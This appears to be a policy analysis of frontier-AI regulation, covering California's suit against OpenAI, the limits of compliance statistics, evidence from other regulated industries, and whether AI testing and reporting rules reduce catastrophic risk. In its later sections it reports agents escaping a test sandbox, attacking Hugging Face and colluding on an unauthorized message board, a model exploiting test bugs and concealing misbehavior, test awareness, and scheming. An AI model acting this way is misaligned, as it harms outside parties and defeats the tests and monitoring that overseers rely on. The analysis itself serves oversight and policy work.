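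The second claim is public nuisance, which in California means something that harms a community or a considerable number of people. According to IBTimes UK, the state argues that the harm unsafe testing could do to companies, public bodies and people online outweighs its value to society. This claim doesn't depend on what OpenAI promised. A developer could follow a weak framework perfectly and still create a nuisance, so nuisance law can cover some of the conduct that SB 53 leaves to the developer's discretion. But a developer can't easily know in advance what a court will consider unsafe.

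The state wants the court to order safer development and testing, and to make OpenAI give up profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant per violation. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities, the penalties would total $400,000, less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. If it counted each misled customer instead, each defendant would owe $2.5 billion for a million customers. Either way, an order to change how the company tests its models could cost it more than the penalties.

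### The dispute over the subpoenas

Bonta announced a formal investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. IBTimes UK mentions an October subpoena, and the complaint refers to more than one. The state alleges that OpenAI obstructed the investigation by refusing to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, quotes the complaint as saying that OpenAI instead provided public information, "self-serving blog posts", and redacted copies of a few dozen communications with outsiders.

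OpenAI disputes that it is secretive. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address what its models did. He cited the technical and independent reports it had published, its stronger safeguards, and a new framework for identifying when agents act against the company's instructions or goals. In a statement also carried by CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he said the suit seemed to single out OpenAI for a problem every major AI lab had identified, and that the company would keep working constructively with the Attorney General.

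Neither account is enough to decide whether OpenAI met its obligations. OpenAI itself gave the state the figure of more than 80 incidents, which is important information. But a count is much less useful to investigators than a record of what each agent did, which safeguard failed and when staff noticed. Companies also often negotiate over how much a subpoena covers, and about two months passed between the September subpoena and the suit. The state's allegations are "based on information and belief", and the state has not proved any of them.

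The dispute matters for compliance estimates whichever side is right. After one of the most publicized AI incidents on record, a state with subpoena power still said it didn't know how many other incidents there had been or how serious they were. An agency enforcing a new federal rule might have a permanent team and clearer rights to documents, which would help. Without them, it could know just as little about other incidents after a less publicized one.

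### Does the suit accuse OpenAI of breaking SB 53?

The front page of the complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and the public nuisance statute but not SB 53, and the Associated Press, Reuters and IBTimes UK don't mention an SB 53 claim in their accounts of the suit. The state could still allege an SB 53 violation within its Unfair Competition Law claim, or add one later, because the "unlawful" part of that law lets plaintiffs sue over a breach of another statute.

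The state's allegations against OpenAI overlap with two of the four kinds of SB 53 violation. The state accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards, and SB 53 prohibits misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk. The state also accuses OpenAI of ignoring its own policies, and SB 53 penalizes large developers that don't follow their frameworks. However, those policies may not be part of OpenAI's framework, and the statements may have concerned ordinary cybersecurity rather than risks on the scale the law covers.

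If the state has not alleged a breach of SB 53, that is weak evidence that OpenAI complied. The Attorney General had good reasons to use other laws. SB 53 caps civil penalties at $1 million per violation, while the Unfair Competition Law and nuisance law also allow the court to order changes in OpenAI's conduct. Proving a breach of a framework would also require internal records of the kind the state says OpenAI withheld. And much of what happened may have fallen outside SB 53's narrow definitions, in which case OpenAI complied with a law that didn't cover the danger.

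An SB 53 claim would be evidence of one alleged violation, discovered in an unusual way. Hugging Face noticed the attack, and the resulting public scrutiny led to the investigation. When a developer skips a test or leaves a bad result out of its summary, there is no outside victim to notice. The state therefore probably detects a much higher share of violations that harm an outside company than of violations that stay inside the developer.

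Four advocacy groups filed a separate suit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, also under the Unfair Competition Law. Their complaint, the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), is dated November 12, four days before the state's suit. The groups are asking for a court order rather than SB 53 penalties, which only the Attorney General can sue for.

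Their complaint partly supports OpenAI's point that the problem is industry-wide. Citing news reports, it alleges that an Anthropic model submitted a false tip to the Philadelphia police and that Anthropic's Claude got past a paywall to reach vote-count data in Georgia. It also cites reports that several developers were investigating dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of attacks and similar losses of control. Those numbers are unproven and probably include events of very different seriousness. But if other developers had as many incidents as OpenAI, an analyst who looked only at the company a state had sued would underestimate noncompliance elsewhere.

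### What a year of data can support

By December 2026, California's SB 53 had been in force for a little over 11 months. The other binding laws have an even shorter record. The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models only since August, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are newer than SB 53.

Even perfect information about one year would leave a wide range of possible compliance rates, because there are so few developers. Suppose five developers each had an independent 55 percent chance of complying with a duty for a year. All five would still comply about 5 percent of the time, so by the usual statistical standard, one year of full compliance can't rule out a true compliance rate as low as 55 percent. Five years of full compliance would raise that lower limit to 89 percent, but developers' behavior could easily change in the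 meantime.

For publishing frameworks, the one-year record agrees with the earlier evidence of nearly full compliance but adds little to it.

When violations of a duty are hard to see, the chance of detecting them matters more than the length of the compliance record. Suppose each of five developers has a 30 percent chance of violating a testing duty in a given year.

| Chance that the state detects a violation | Chance that the state finds none in a year |
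|---|---|
| 90 percent | 21% |
| 50 percent | 44% |
| 10 percent | 86% |

If detection is good, a year without a known violation is reasonable evidence of compliance. But if the state detects only one violation in ten, it would probably find nothing even if nearly a third of developers broke the rule. SB 53 has no routine audits, so the bottom row seems closer to the truth for testing and internal use.

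Detected violations don't give a compliance rate either. One proven breach by OpenAI would show that its chance of complying was below 100 percent, but not whether it was 95 or 50 percent. It would also be weak evidence about the other developers, whose frameworks contain different promises.

More years under SB 53 would provide more evidence on compliance, but Congress could end the state's record soon after it began, unless a federal agency kept collecting the same information. SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law preempts it, and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors named it as one of the laws they wanted to displace. SB 53 also allows California's Office of Emergency Services to accept compliance with an equivalent federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own.

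California could use the reports it already receives to estimate how often developers report incidents. Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, so the office could check how many of those incidents developers had reported too. If outsiders reported ten qualifying incidents and developers had reported six of them on time, the estimated reporting rate would be 60 percent. That would probably be too high for incidents in general, because outsiders mostly find incidents that spread beyond the company, which are the hardest for a developer to hide.

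## Did compliance reduce harm in other industries?

Planning, disclosure and audit rules have reduced pollution and contamination in several industries where the harm could be measured often. Programs worked less well where firms assessed themselves or knew when a test was coming. There is much less evidence on rare disasters, which happen too rarely to show whether a rule prevented any. Volkswagen and Boeing, both large and closely watched, won official approval for dangerous products. Volkswagen broke the rules to get it, while Boeing's aircraft had a valid certificate.

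### Rules that require a plan

A law that makes a developer write and follow a safety framework is an example of management-based regulation. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, use this term for rules that require a firm to analyze its own risks and plan how to control them. They distinguish these rules from two more familiar kinds, illustrated here with a meat plant.

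| Kind of rule | What the firm must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Technology-based | Use a specified method or device | Install a certain type of refrigerator |
| Performance-based | Achieve a specified result | Keep bacteria in the finished meat below a limit |
| Management-based | Find its own hazards and plan how to control them | Identify each step where meat could become contaminated, set a limit there and monitor it |

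Coglianese and Lazer argue that management-based regulation suits industries where the regulator can't easily measure the harm and where no single device works for every firm, because firms differ or technology changes quickly. Frontier AI seems to meet both conditions. There are few developers, but their methods change from year to year, and they know more than any regulator about what their models might do.

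A firm's knowledge of its own hazards also makes the rule easy to evade. The firm may write a plan that is cheap to carry out, or leave out hazards an inspector is unlikely to notice. Coglianese and Lazer point out that the hazards only a firm's own experts would recognize are often the ones it can most easily hide.

An account of American seafood plants shows how little inspectors may see. The Food and Drug Administration required fish processors to write plans for controlling contamination, and after three years most still had plans that broke the rule. Inspectors came about once a year and usually examined one product line. During about half of these visits the line wasn't running, so they could only review paperwork. These compliance figures don't show whether the fish became safer.

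Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, looked at harm more directly, using data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants. In the 1990s, 14 states began requiring plants to review their processes and set goals and procedures for reducing toxic chemicals. Toxic releases fell further at plants under these laws than at other plants, and the regulated plants were more likely to change their operations so that they produced less waste in the first place.

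Under some laws of this kind, a plant could comply fully without changing anything. Massachusetts required a state-authorized planner to certify each plan, according to Coglianese and Lazer, but did not require the plant to carry it out or make it public. If releases fell even under laws like this, some managers probably found improvements worth making once they had to look for them.

The reduction in releases also depends on what a plant does as a result of its plan, so two plants with equally compliant plans could get very different results. EPA estimates that the average project to reduce waste at its source lowers releases by 9 to 16 percent. Switching to different materials lowers them by 20 percent, while better training and operating practices lower them by only 5 percent.

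Planning may also achieve less over time, because a plant that has already replaced its worst solvent has fewer cheap improvements left for its next plan. An analyst should therefore have evidence from later years before assuming the early rate of improvement will continue.

These studies share a problem with their data, which come from the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database in which plants report their own releases. A plant generally has to report a chemical if it uses more than 10,000 pounds of it in a year. A plant that cuts its use from 10,500 pounds to 9,900 has reduced it by only 6 percent, but its reported releases of that chemical could drop to zero. Bennear also examined whether plants had begun reporting fewer chemicals, which would be a sign that they were falling below the threshold. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a Brandeis University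 working paper on pollution-prevention plans, adds that closer monitoring can make reported releases rise or fall, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports.

### Reports to customers

In 1996, Congress required water suppliers to give customers an annual report on contaminants and any violations of drinking water standards. *The impacts of the "right to know"* (Bennear and Olmstead, 2008) examined 517 water systems in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. Larger utilities, which had to mail the reports to customers, reduced total violations by 30 to 44 percent. The Transparency Policy Project reports that the study estimated a 40 to 57 percent reduction in severe health violations.

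The disclosure duty presumably worked indirectly, by making utilities more careful to obey other rules that already limited contaminants. Managers could use test results to check whether a repair had helped, and customers who read about a violation knew whom to call. Without those limits and tests, the reports would have contained much less for anyone to act on.

The study is limited as evidence about harm because Bennear and Olmstead counted violations, not illnesses, and all the utilities were in one state. The Transparency Policy Project notes that the federal Government Accountability Office was less optimistic about the reports in 2011.

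Utilities might also have fixed the problems customers notice and neglected the rest. Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2023) examined this possibility in a nationwide study, *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, and found no evidence that utilities had reduced noticeable violations by allowing more violations of other standards. That is encouraging, because a firm can often improve the numbers it has to publish by shifting effort away from things it doesn't have to report.

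Large industrial firms responded less well to disclosure. Doshi, Dowell and Toffel studied thousands of plants after the EPA expanded the list of chemicals they had to report. The plants that improved fastest tended to be smaller than average, privately owned and close to their headquarters. Large firms reduced their overall emissions but did not significantly reduce particularly harmful emissions.

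One possible reason is that outsiders pay most attention to the total. The result weakens the idea that publicity alone will get a famous company to address its worst risks. A frontier developer might similarly fix the many small failures that users complain about and leave a rare, dangerous one unfixed.

### A safety program without penalties

American chemical companies created the Responsible Care program in 1989, after a series of disasters damaged the whole industry's reputation. The worst was the 1984 accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. Every member of the Chemical Manufacturers Association had to adopt the program, which included more than 100 management practices. Members set their own targets, assessed their own progress and sent the association an annual report signed by the chief executive.

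When King and Lenox evaluated the program in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, the association had not expelled any member for failing to meet the requirements. They followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, including three years before the program began. About 130 of the firms were members of the association in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, using the quantity at which a firm must report an accidental spill. That quantity is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts 5,000 times as much. They then estimated what a plant of a given size in a given part of the industry would normally emit, and measured how far each plant's emissions were above or below that level.

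Weighting releases by toxicity can change the result substantially. Suppose a plant releases 10,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol and 10 pounds of arsenic. If it halves the alcohol, its total releases in pounds fall by about 50 percent, but its toxicity-weighted releases fall by only 8 percent. Bennear's finding on planning laws concerned total pounds, so it doesn't show how much the danger fell.

King and Lenox found no evidence that members of Responsible Care improved faster than other firms, and in their main model members improved more slowly. When they controlled for lasting differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant, so they were cautious about claiming that the program made members worse. Firms with high emissions for their part of the industry were more likely to join, perhaps because membership gave them some protection from criticism.

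The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the same period. Without data on non-members, an evaluator could easily have credited Responsible Care with much of the drop. Non-members began improving faster after 1990, while members continued at roughly their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have helped by drawing outside attention to firms that hadn't joined, but other changes in those years could also explain the pattern.

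King and Lenox's results leave most of the variation in emissions unexplained, and Responsible Care members may have looked dirtier at the start because they reported more carefully. Although the Bhopal disaster had helped to prompt the program, King and Lenox didn't use accidents to judge it, because accidents were too rare to reveal much about a firm's performance. This limitation matters more for catastrophic risk, since the program could in principle have made another Bhopal less likely without any sign of it in their data.

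The American nuclear industry had a program with stronger enforcement. King and Lenox cite Joseph Rees's 1994 study, which credits the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. The institute could pass its assessments to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and did so twice. In one of those cases, the commission ordered a shutdown.

The nuclear power industry resembles frontier AI in having few companies, all of which suffer if one has an accident. But regulation had reduced competition between nuclear operators, so a company lost less by being careful, whereas AI developers are racing each other. Rees's conclusion also comes from a detailed study of one industry, which could not compare members with non-members the way King and Lenox could.

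### Who pays for the test

An outside audit may not help if the auditor depends on the company. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year randomized trial that tested this in Gujarat, India. Industrial plants there had to have environmental audits, and each normally chose and paid its own auditor. These auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although true emissions were typically higher.

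For some plants, the researchers changed how auditors got work and were paid, to give them an incentive to report accurately. The auditors' reports became more truthful, and far fewer plants falsely passed. Those plants also reduced their pollution, which matters most here because the reports could have become more accurate without any reduction in harm.

The trial also shows why an analyst should be wary of recorded compliance rates. Suppose ten plants each emit 130 units against a limit of 100, but their auditors all report 98, so recorded compliance is 100 percent. With honest auditors, six of the plants reduce their emissions to 95 and the other four do nothing. Recorded compliance falls to 60 percent, even though total emissions have fallen.

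| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded compliance | 100% | 60% |
| True compliance | 0% | 60% |
| Average emissions | 130 | 109 |

The reform makes reported compliance much lower, even though pollution falls by 16 percent. A federal AI rule could produce the same pattern in its first years if it replaced auditors who depended on developers with independent ones.

Audits of Gujarat's plants were easier to check than audits of AI developers, because someone else could measure the same emissions and compare the result with the auditor's. The trial therefore can't show how much independent auditors achieve when nobody has a reliable measurement to check them against. It also changed several of the auditors' incentives at once, so it doesn't show which change mattered most.

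Outside monitors can also lose their independence over time. *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, a 2026 conference paper, examines a reform in China that put an outside firm in charge of each city's air-quality stations. The stations' pollution readings kept falling in later years, while satellite measurements stayed flat after an initial drop. Satellites are less precise, but local officials can't tamper with them in the same way. The gap suggests that manipulation of the station readings gradually increased, even though outside firms ran the stations.

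### Who knows when the test is coming

Under the Clean Air Act, some American air-quality monitors ran only one day in six, on a schedule known in advance. Using satellite data, Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, found that the air in those areas was significantly worse on days when the monitors were off. The difference came from short-term cuts in pollution on monitored days, especially when pollution was high and an area risked violating the federal standard.

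Suppose the air quality standard is an average of 12 units, and an area is monitored one day in every six. It has 10 units on monitored days and 13 on the other days. Its official average is 10, so it appears to comply, but people there breathe an average of 12.5.

Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests to Zou that local governments helped coordinate the cuts. The largest gaps were in areas with a lot of wood-product manufacturing and mining, according to the American Economic Association. This is a correlation across areas, so it doesn't show which companies adjusted their operations. The companies that did may not have broken any rule, since a factory can often choose which day to run its most polluting operations.

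A regulator can reduce this problem by penalizing missing data. In an interview with Resources for the Future, Zou said that when a power plant in EPA's Acid Rain Program failed to supply enough data, EPA filled the gap with the highest recent reading. A broken monitor therefore made the plant look worse, and plants supplied nearly all the required data.

Fines can raise compliance, as they did at paper mills, but they work only if the regulator knows what to measure. When a harm is hard to monitor, the regulator may have no evidence on which to base a fine.

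### Volkswagen and Boeing

Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States with software that detected emissions tests. The software ran the emission controls fully during a test but weakened them on the road, where some models emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which are harmful to breathe.

Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by testing cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments. They published their results in 2014, and California regulators and EPA then pressed Volkswagen for an explanation. EPA accused the company of violating the Clean Air Act in September 2015, and Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2017.

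The cars passed the official tests but had never complied with the law, which bans this kind of software. An analyst relying on those tests would have put their compliance rate at 100 percent, when the true rate was zero. The emission limits could still have worked if the company had obeyed them, but regulators needed a less predictable test.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017 after delegating much of the checking to Boeing employees, as US law allows. A new system called MCAS could automatically push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor. In its safety analysis, Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognize and correct a malfunction.

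Faulty sensor readings activated MCAS, flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total, although both had valid certificates. A House committee investigation concluded in 2020 that two crashes of a compliant airplane showed that the regulatory system needed repair.

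In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. The deception kept information about the system out of manuals and training materials, and better enforcement might have exposed this violation. But MCAS's reliance on one sensor was part of a design the FAA had approved, so checking each aircraft against its certificate would not have removed the danger.

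For an analyst, the two cases are therefore mainly warnings against overestimating compliance (Volkswagen) and effectiveness (Boeing). The FAA needed to question Boeing's assumptions about pilots, and that task is harder to delegate to people whose employer wants the aircraft approved.

Both failures happened at famous companies that had a great deal to lose from a scandal. Managers under pressure to sell a product may not expect a scandal.

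### What rare catastrophes lack

The rules that worked best dealt with harm that people could measure before a disaster. A chemist can test a water sample this week and again next month. But as Coglianese and Lazer note, no laboratory test can show whether a plant handles chemicals safely enough to avoid an explosion, and most unsafe plants won't explode in any given year.

The strongest justification for management-based regulation is that regulators can't measure the harm, but Bennear needed plants' annual reports of their releases to show that it worked. Her results are good evidence that mandatory planning can change what firms do, but much weaker evidence about a plan to prevent an event that has never happened, because neither the firm nor the regulator finds out whether the plan works.

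Rare catastrophes also give regulators little evidence about whether a rule works. Suppose an industry has a 2 percent chance of a disaster each year, and a new rule halves it to 1 percent. The chance of 20 years without a disaster rises from 67 to 82 percent, so that outcome would be likely whether or not the rule worked. An agency could need most of a century to collect clearer statistics.

Investigators can learn a lot from a single accident if they can work out its cause. After the second MAX crash, regulators grounded the fleet, and Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare two sensors. But the aircraft had kept flying for more than four months after the first crash, and the second killed 157 people. Waiting to learn from an accident is unacceptable if the first one could kill thousands. Near misses are a better source of lessons, if firms notice them and report them honestly.

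Regulators can use independent testers even when disasters are rare. They can choose and pay the inspectors, vary the timing of tests and compare one tester's results with another's. The road tests of Volkswagen's cars and the Gujarat trial both suggest that this is worth doing, but testers still need to measure something closely related to the danger.

Whoever receives the reports must also be able to act on them. Water customers could complain about last year's violations, but the public usually learns about a catastrophic hazard only after an accident, so someone with access to confidential assessments has to act earlier. In the nuclear industry, a commission had the power to shut down a reactor before it caused any harm. A rule that sends reports to an office without comparable authority would not meet this condition, even if every company reported on time.

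The National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* considers rules meant to focus managers' attention on catastrophic risk. The National Academies say regulators tend to combine management-system rules with narrower ones aimed at particular sources of risk, and must consider whether they can audit firms and motivate them to comply. Including narrower rules helps with measurement, because an inspector can check whether a pressure valve opens when it should but can't observe a one-in-a-thousand chance of an explosion.

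To estimate how much a rule reduces harm, an analyst has to know how much of the risk comes from the problem the rule fixes. If faulty valves cause 30 percent of the explosion risk, a rule that makes every valve work removes at most 30 percent of it. In an established industry, engineers can estimate that share from past accidents and equipment tests. For a danger that has never caused an accident, the estimate is largely a judgment, and a high compliance rate doesn't make it any more accurate.

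## Would compliance with AI testing and reporting rules reduce catastrophic risk?

Full compliance with testing and reporting rules would probably reduce catastrophic risk, but by much less than 100 percent. A test or report prevents harm only if it leads someone to act in time. Developers have delayed and restricted models because of test results, so testing can work. But models sometimes cheat on tests or recognize that they are being tested, and some dangers arise before release, when rules that apply only at release have not taken effect. The federal center that tests models also receives only $10 million a year.

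### From a test to a smaller risk

In the example of the 100 plants, the device halved each plant's harm directly. A test removes no risk by itself. It helps only if four things happen:

- the test looks for the danger that would cause the harm
- it measures that danger correctly
- the result reaches someone with the authority to delay or change the model
- that person changes the decision

Similarly, an incident report reduces risk only if the developer notices the incident and describes it truthfully, an official reads and understands the report, and someone acts on it before the same problem causes worse harm.

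If each of the four testing steps has a 70 percent chance of succeeding once the earlier ones have succeeded, all four succeed 24 percent of the time (0.7⁴). A developer that ran every required test would then leave about three-quarters of the risk in place, even if success at all four steps removed the danger completely.

| Success rate of each step | Share of the risk removed |
|---|---|
| All four at 70 percent | 24% |
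| Three at 70 percent, one at 100 percent | 34% |
| All four at 90 percent | 66% |
| Three at 90 percent, one at 10 percent | 7% |

These rates are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones for frontier AI. The weakest step deserves the most attention because, as the bottom row shows, better tests will achieve very little if officials almost never act on the results.

An average rate for each step can also mislead. Suppose half the developers succeed at every step and the other half succeed at each step only 40 percent of the time. The average for each step is still 70 percent, but if the two groups pose equal risks, testing now removes 51 percent of the total risk. Nearly all of that reduction comes from the careful half. Among the careless developers, who are presumably the reason for having a rule, testing removes less than 3 percent of the risk.

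A reporting rule can also reduce risk even if no one acts on the reports. Developers that must publish their findings may take more care beforehand, as Massachusetts water utilities apparently did once they had to mail reports to customers. The four steps leave out this effect, so they could understate how much a rule reduces risk.

### Can tests measure the danger?

In June, METR (2026) had difficulty estimating the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The estimate was difficult because the model often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task prohibited. METR detected more cheating than it had with any other public model in the same setup.

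The estimate depended heavily on how METR scored the cheating.

| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

Suppose a developer's framework required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 50 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would fall below the threshold under METR's usual method and above it under the other two. The developer could run the test exactly as the framework required and still not know whether the model needed the safeguards.

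METR considered none of the three figures robust, but still concluded that the model did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this conclusion on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be right, but it is an expert judgment that rests partly on the developer's own data, which makes it weaker evidence than an independent measurement.

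Testing is also immature for AI agents, which carry out many steps without a person prompting each one. In the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, an incoming assistant professor at the University of California, Berkeley, says there is no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world. A tester who checks only whether an agent booked the right flight could miss a serious mistake it made along the way.

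A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. Researchers call the ability to recognize tests evaluation awareness. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) report in *EvalDetectBench* that frontier models often have this ability, and warn that test results become less valid if the models behave differently in ordinary use. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect emissions tests, but an AI model may pick up the ability without anyone intending it.

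In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research trained versions of two models to reason about rules against scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals their developer did not intend. OpenAI reported that the rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent for one model and from 8.7 percent to 0.3 percent for the other. It also cautioned that the models might have become better at recognizing tests. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) points out that some of the improvement could therefore disappear outside tests.

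AI models may behave more safely when they suspect a test, but the size of this effect is uncertain. *SayDo* (2026) gave models hazardous tasks, some of which involved controlling simulated robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 percent of the episodes in which its written reasoning mentioned a possible test, compared with 39 percent of the others. If the model suspected a test whenever it was tested, and the suspicion caused the difference, tests would understate its rate of unsafe behavior by more than a third.

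However, such suspicions appeared in the models' reasoning in only 19 percent of single-turn episodes and 6 percent of episodes with continuing robot control. At the higher rate, testers would measure about 36 percent unsafe behavior when the true figure was 39 percent, a fairly small error. The study also found that the suspicions had no systematic effect on outcomes. In one episode, the model reasoned that it was probably in an evaluation where it ought to refuse, then carried out the dangerous task anyway. The measurement error could be larger if models recognize tests without mentioning it in their reasoning.

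GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehavior fairly openly, and OpenAI's monitoring caught incidents that the company then shared with METR. METR found this somewhat reassuring because, to METR, it suggested that OpenAI would also have noticed more serious tendencies. Apollo Research also reports, on its *Scheming research* page, no evidence that the model posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models it was compared with. But this comparison is reassuring only if those earlier models were safe enough.

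METR also warned that it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because the models might have learned to avoid detection. For a regulator, fewer bad results could mean either that models had become safer or that the tests had stopped working. METR says evaluators can't tell which through ordinary testing before release and would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

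### The Hugging Face incident

A test can measure one danger well and still miss another. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software vulnerabilities, with some safeguards reduced to show their full abilities. Agents running on the models escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently looking for answers to the test.

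METR's investigators found that roughly 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and files on a message board OpenAI had not authorized. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the attackers ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

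OpenAI had several earlier warnings. The dates below come from Axios and from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of agents reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop |
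| July 5 | OpenAI opened a security incident after an outage; it later resumed its evaluations |
| July 11 | Agents ran commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed the attack |
| July 20 | OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents |
| July 21 | OpenAI disclosed its involvement |

OpenAI says it found the connection through its own security monitoring on July 20, but California says in its complaint that Hugging Face discovered it. In both accounts, OpenAI made the connection more than a week after the attack began.

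The evaluation was meant to measure hacking skill, but it also showed that agents tended to work together without permission and attack outsiders to get a better score, which was arguably the more important finding. OpenAI's staff had seen signs of this behavior in May, but the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or understand its significance.

OpenAI's account also describes how training may have encouraged the behavior. In some training runs, agents received rewards after getting around restrictions. In one case, an agent copied the program it was supposed to recreate and scored well. A test just before release might have caught the resulting behavior, but monitoring during training could have caught it sooner.

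Rules that require testing before release, or a public report at release, would not have covered the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI (2026) said in its July statement that the model was an internal research prototype it never intended to release. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* identifies the same gap in the European Union's AI Act, whose duty to report serious incidents begins once a developer places a model on the market. Some release-stage duties might have applied to GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller role and whose launch safety report OpenAI published on July 9.

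A reporting duty that covered internal models could have helped more. If OpenAI had recognized the June 27 alert as a loss of control and reported it within 72 hours, the deadline in the FRONTIER Act, the government would have known by June 30, 11 days before agents ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. If the company had reported the late-May observations just as quickly, the government would have had about six weeks' warning.

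But OpenAI's staff did not understand what they were seeing, so the 72 hours might not have begun. A larger fine wouldn't have made them understand it, though it might have given the company a reason to set up a better system for passing warnings to its leaders.

The incident also shows that testing can cause harm. OpenAI had reduced its models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities. A rule that required more such tests without secure places to run them could increase the risk it was meant to reduce, and an analyst would have to subtract that increase from the rule's benefits.

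### Who would read the reports?

The Commerce Department's testing center would be a natural place to send test results. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). A new law might create a separate office, as the FRONTIER Act would, but the center's record is the best available evidence of federal capacity.

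CAISI says it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that people widely regard CAISI's technical staff as among the strongest in Washington. They include Paul Christiano, who used to lead work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended.

CAISI's budget is small for its job. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* puts it at $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in that much revenue in less than 80 minutes. A House bill would raise the budget to $20 million a year, but its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the center will eventually need closer to $100 million. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told Congress that recruiting is hard because people with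 the right skills can earn much more in the private sector.

The Associated Press puts the American center's budget at about one-eighth of that of its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute. Transformer also counts a government loan, which brings the American center to about $15 million this year. It says the British institute has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff.

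Reports could quickly overwhelm an office of this size. OpenAI disclosed roughly 80 losses of control to California. If five developers each reported 80 incidents a year, and each incident took one investigator four weeks, the office would need about 35 investigators. At $250,000 each, they would cost almost $9 million, leaving little money for testing models.

Four weeks could be too short for a serious case. METR has called for independent investigations into why agents misbehave, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behavior and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. The Decoder reports that a full investigation could take weeks or months, although a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. Most incidents would presumably need less work, so the office would have to be good at identifying the few serious ones.

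The center has also lacked stable leadership. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director in April. His successor, Chris Fall, left about three months later, and the head of the center's parent institute became acting director, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. The center still had no permanent director in early November.

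Transformer reports that in June the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments of models, so the public can't tell whether they have become worse or less frequent. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that more than two dozen organizations had asked the White House to publish its voluntary AI security framework, which outsiders could also use to check the government's work.

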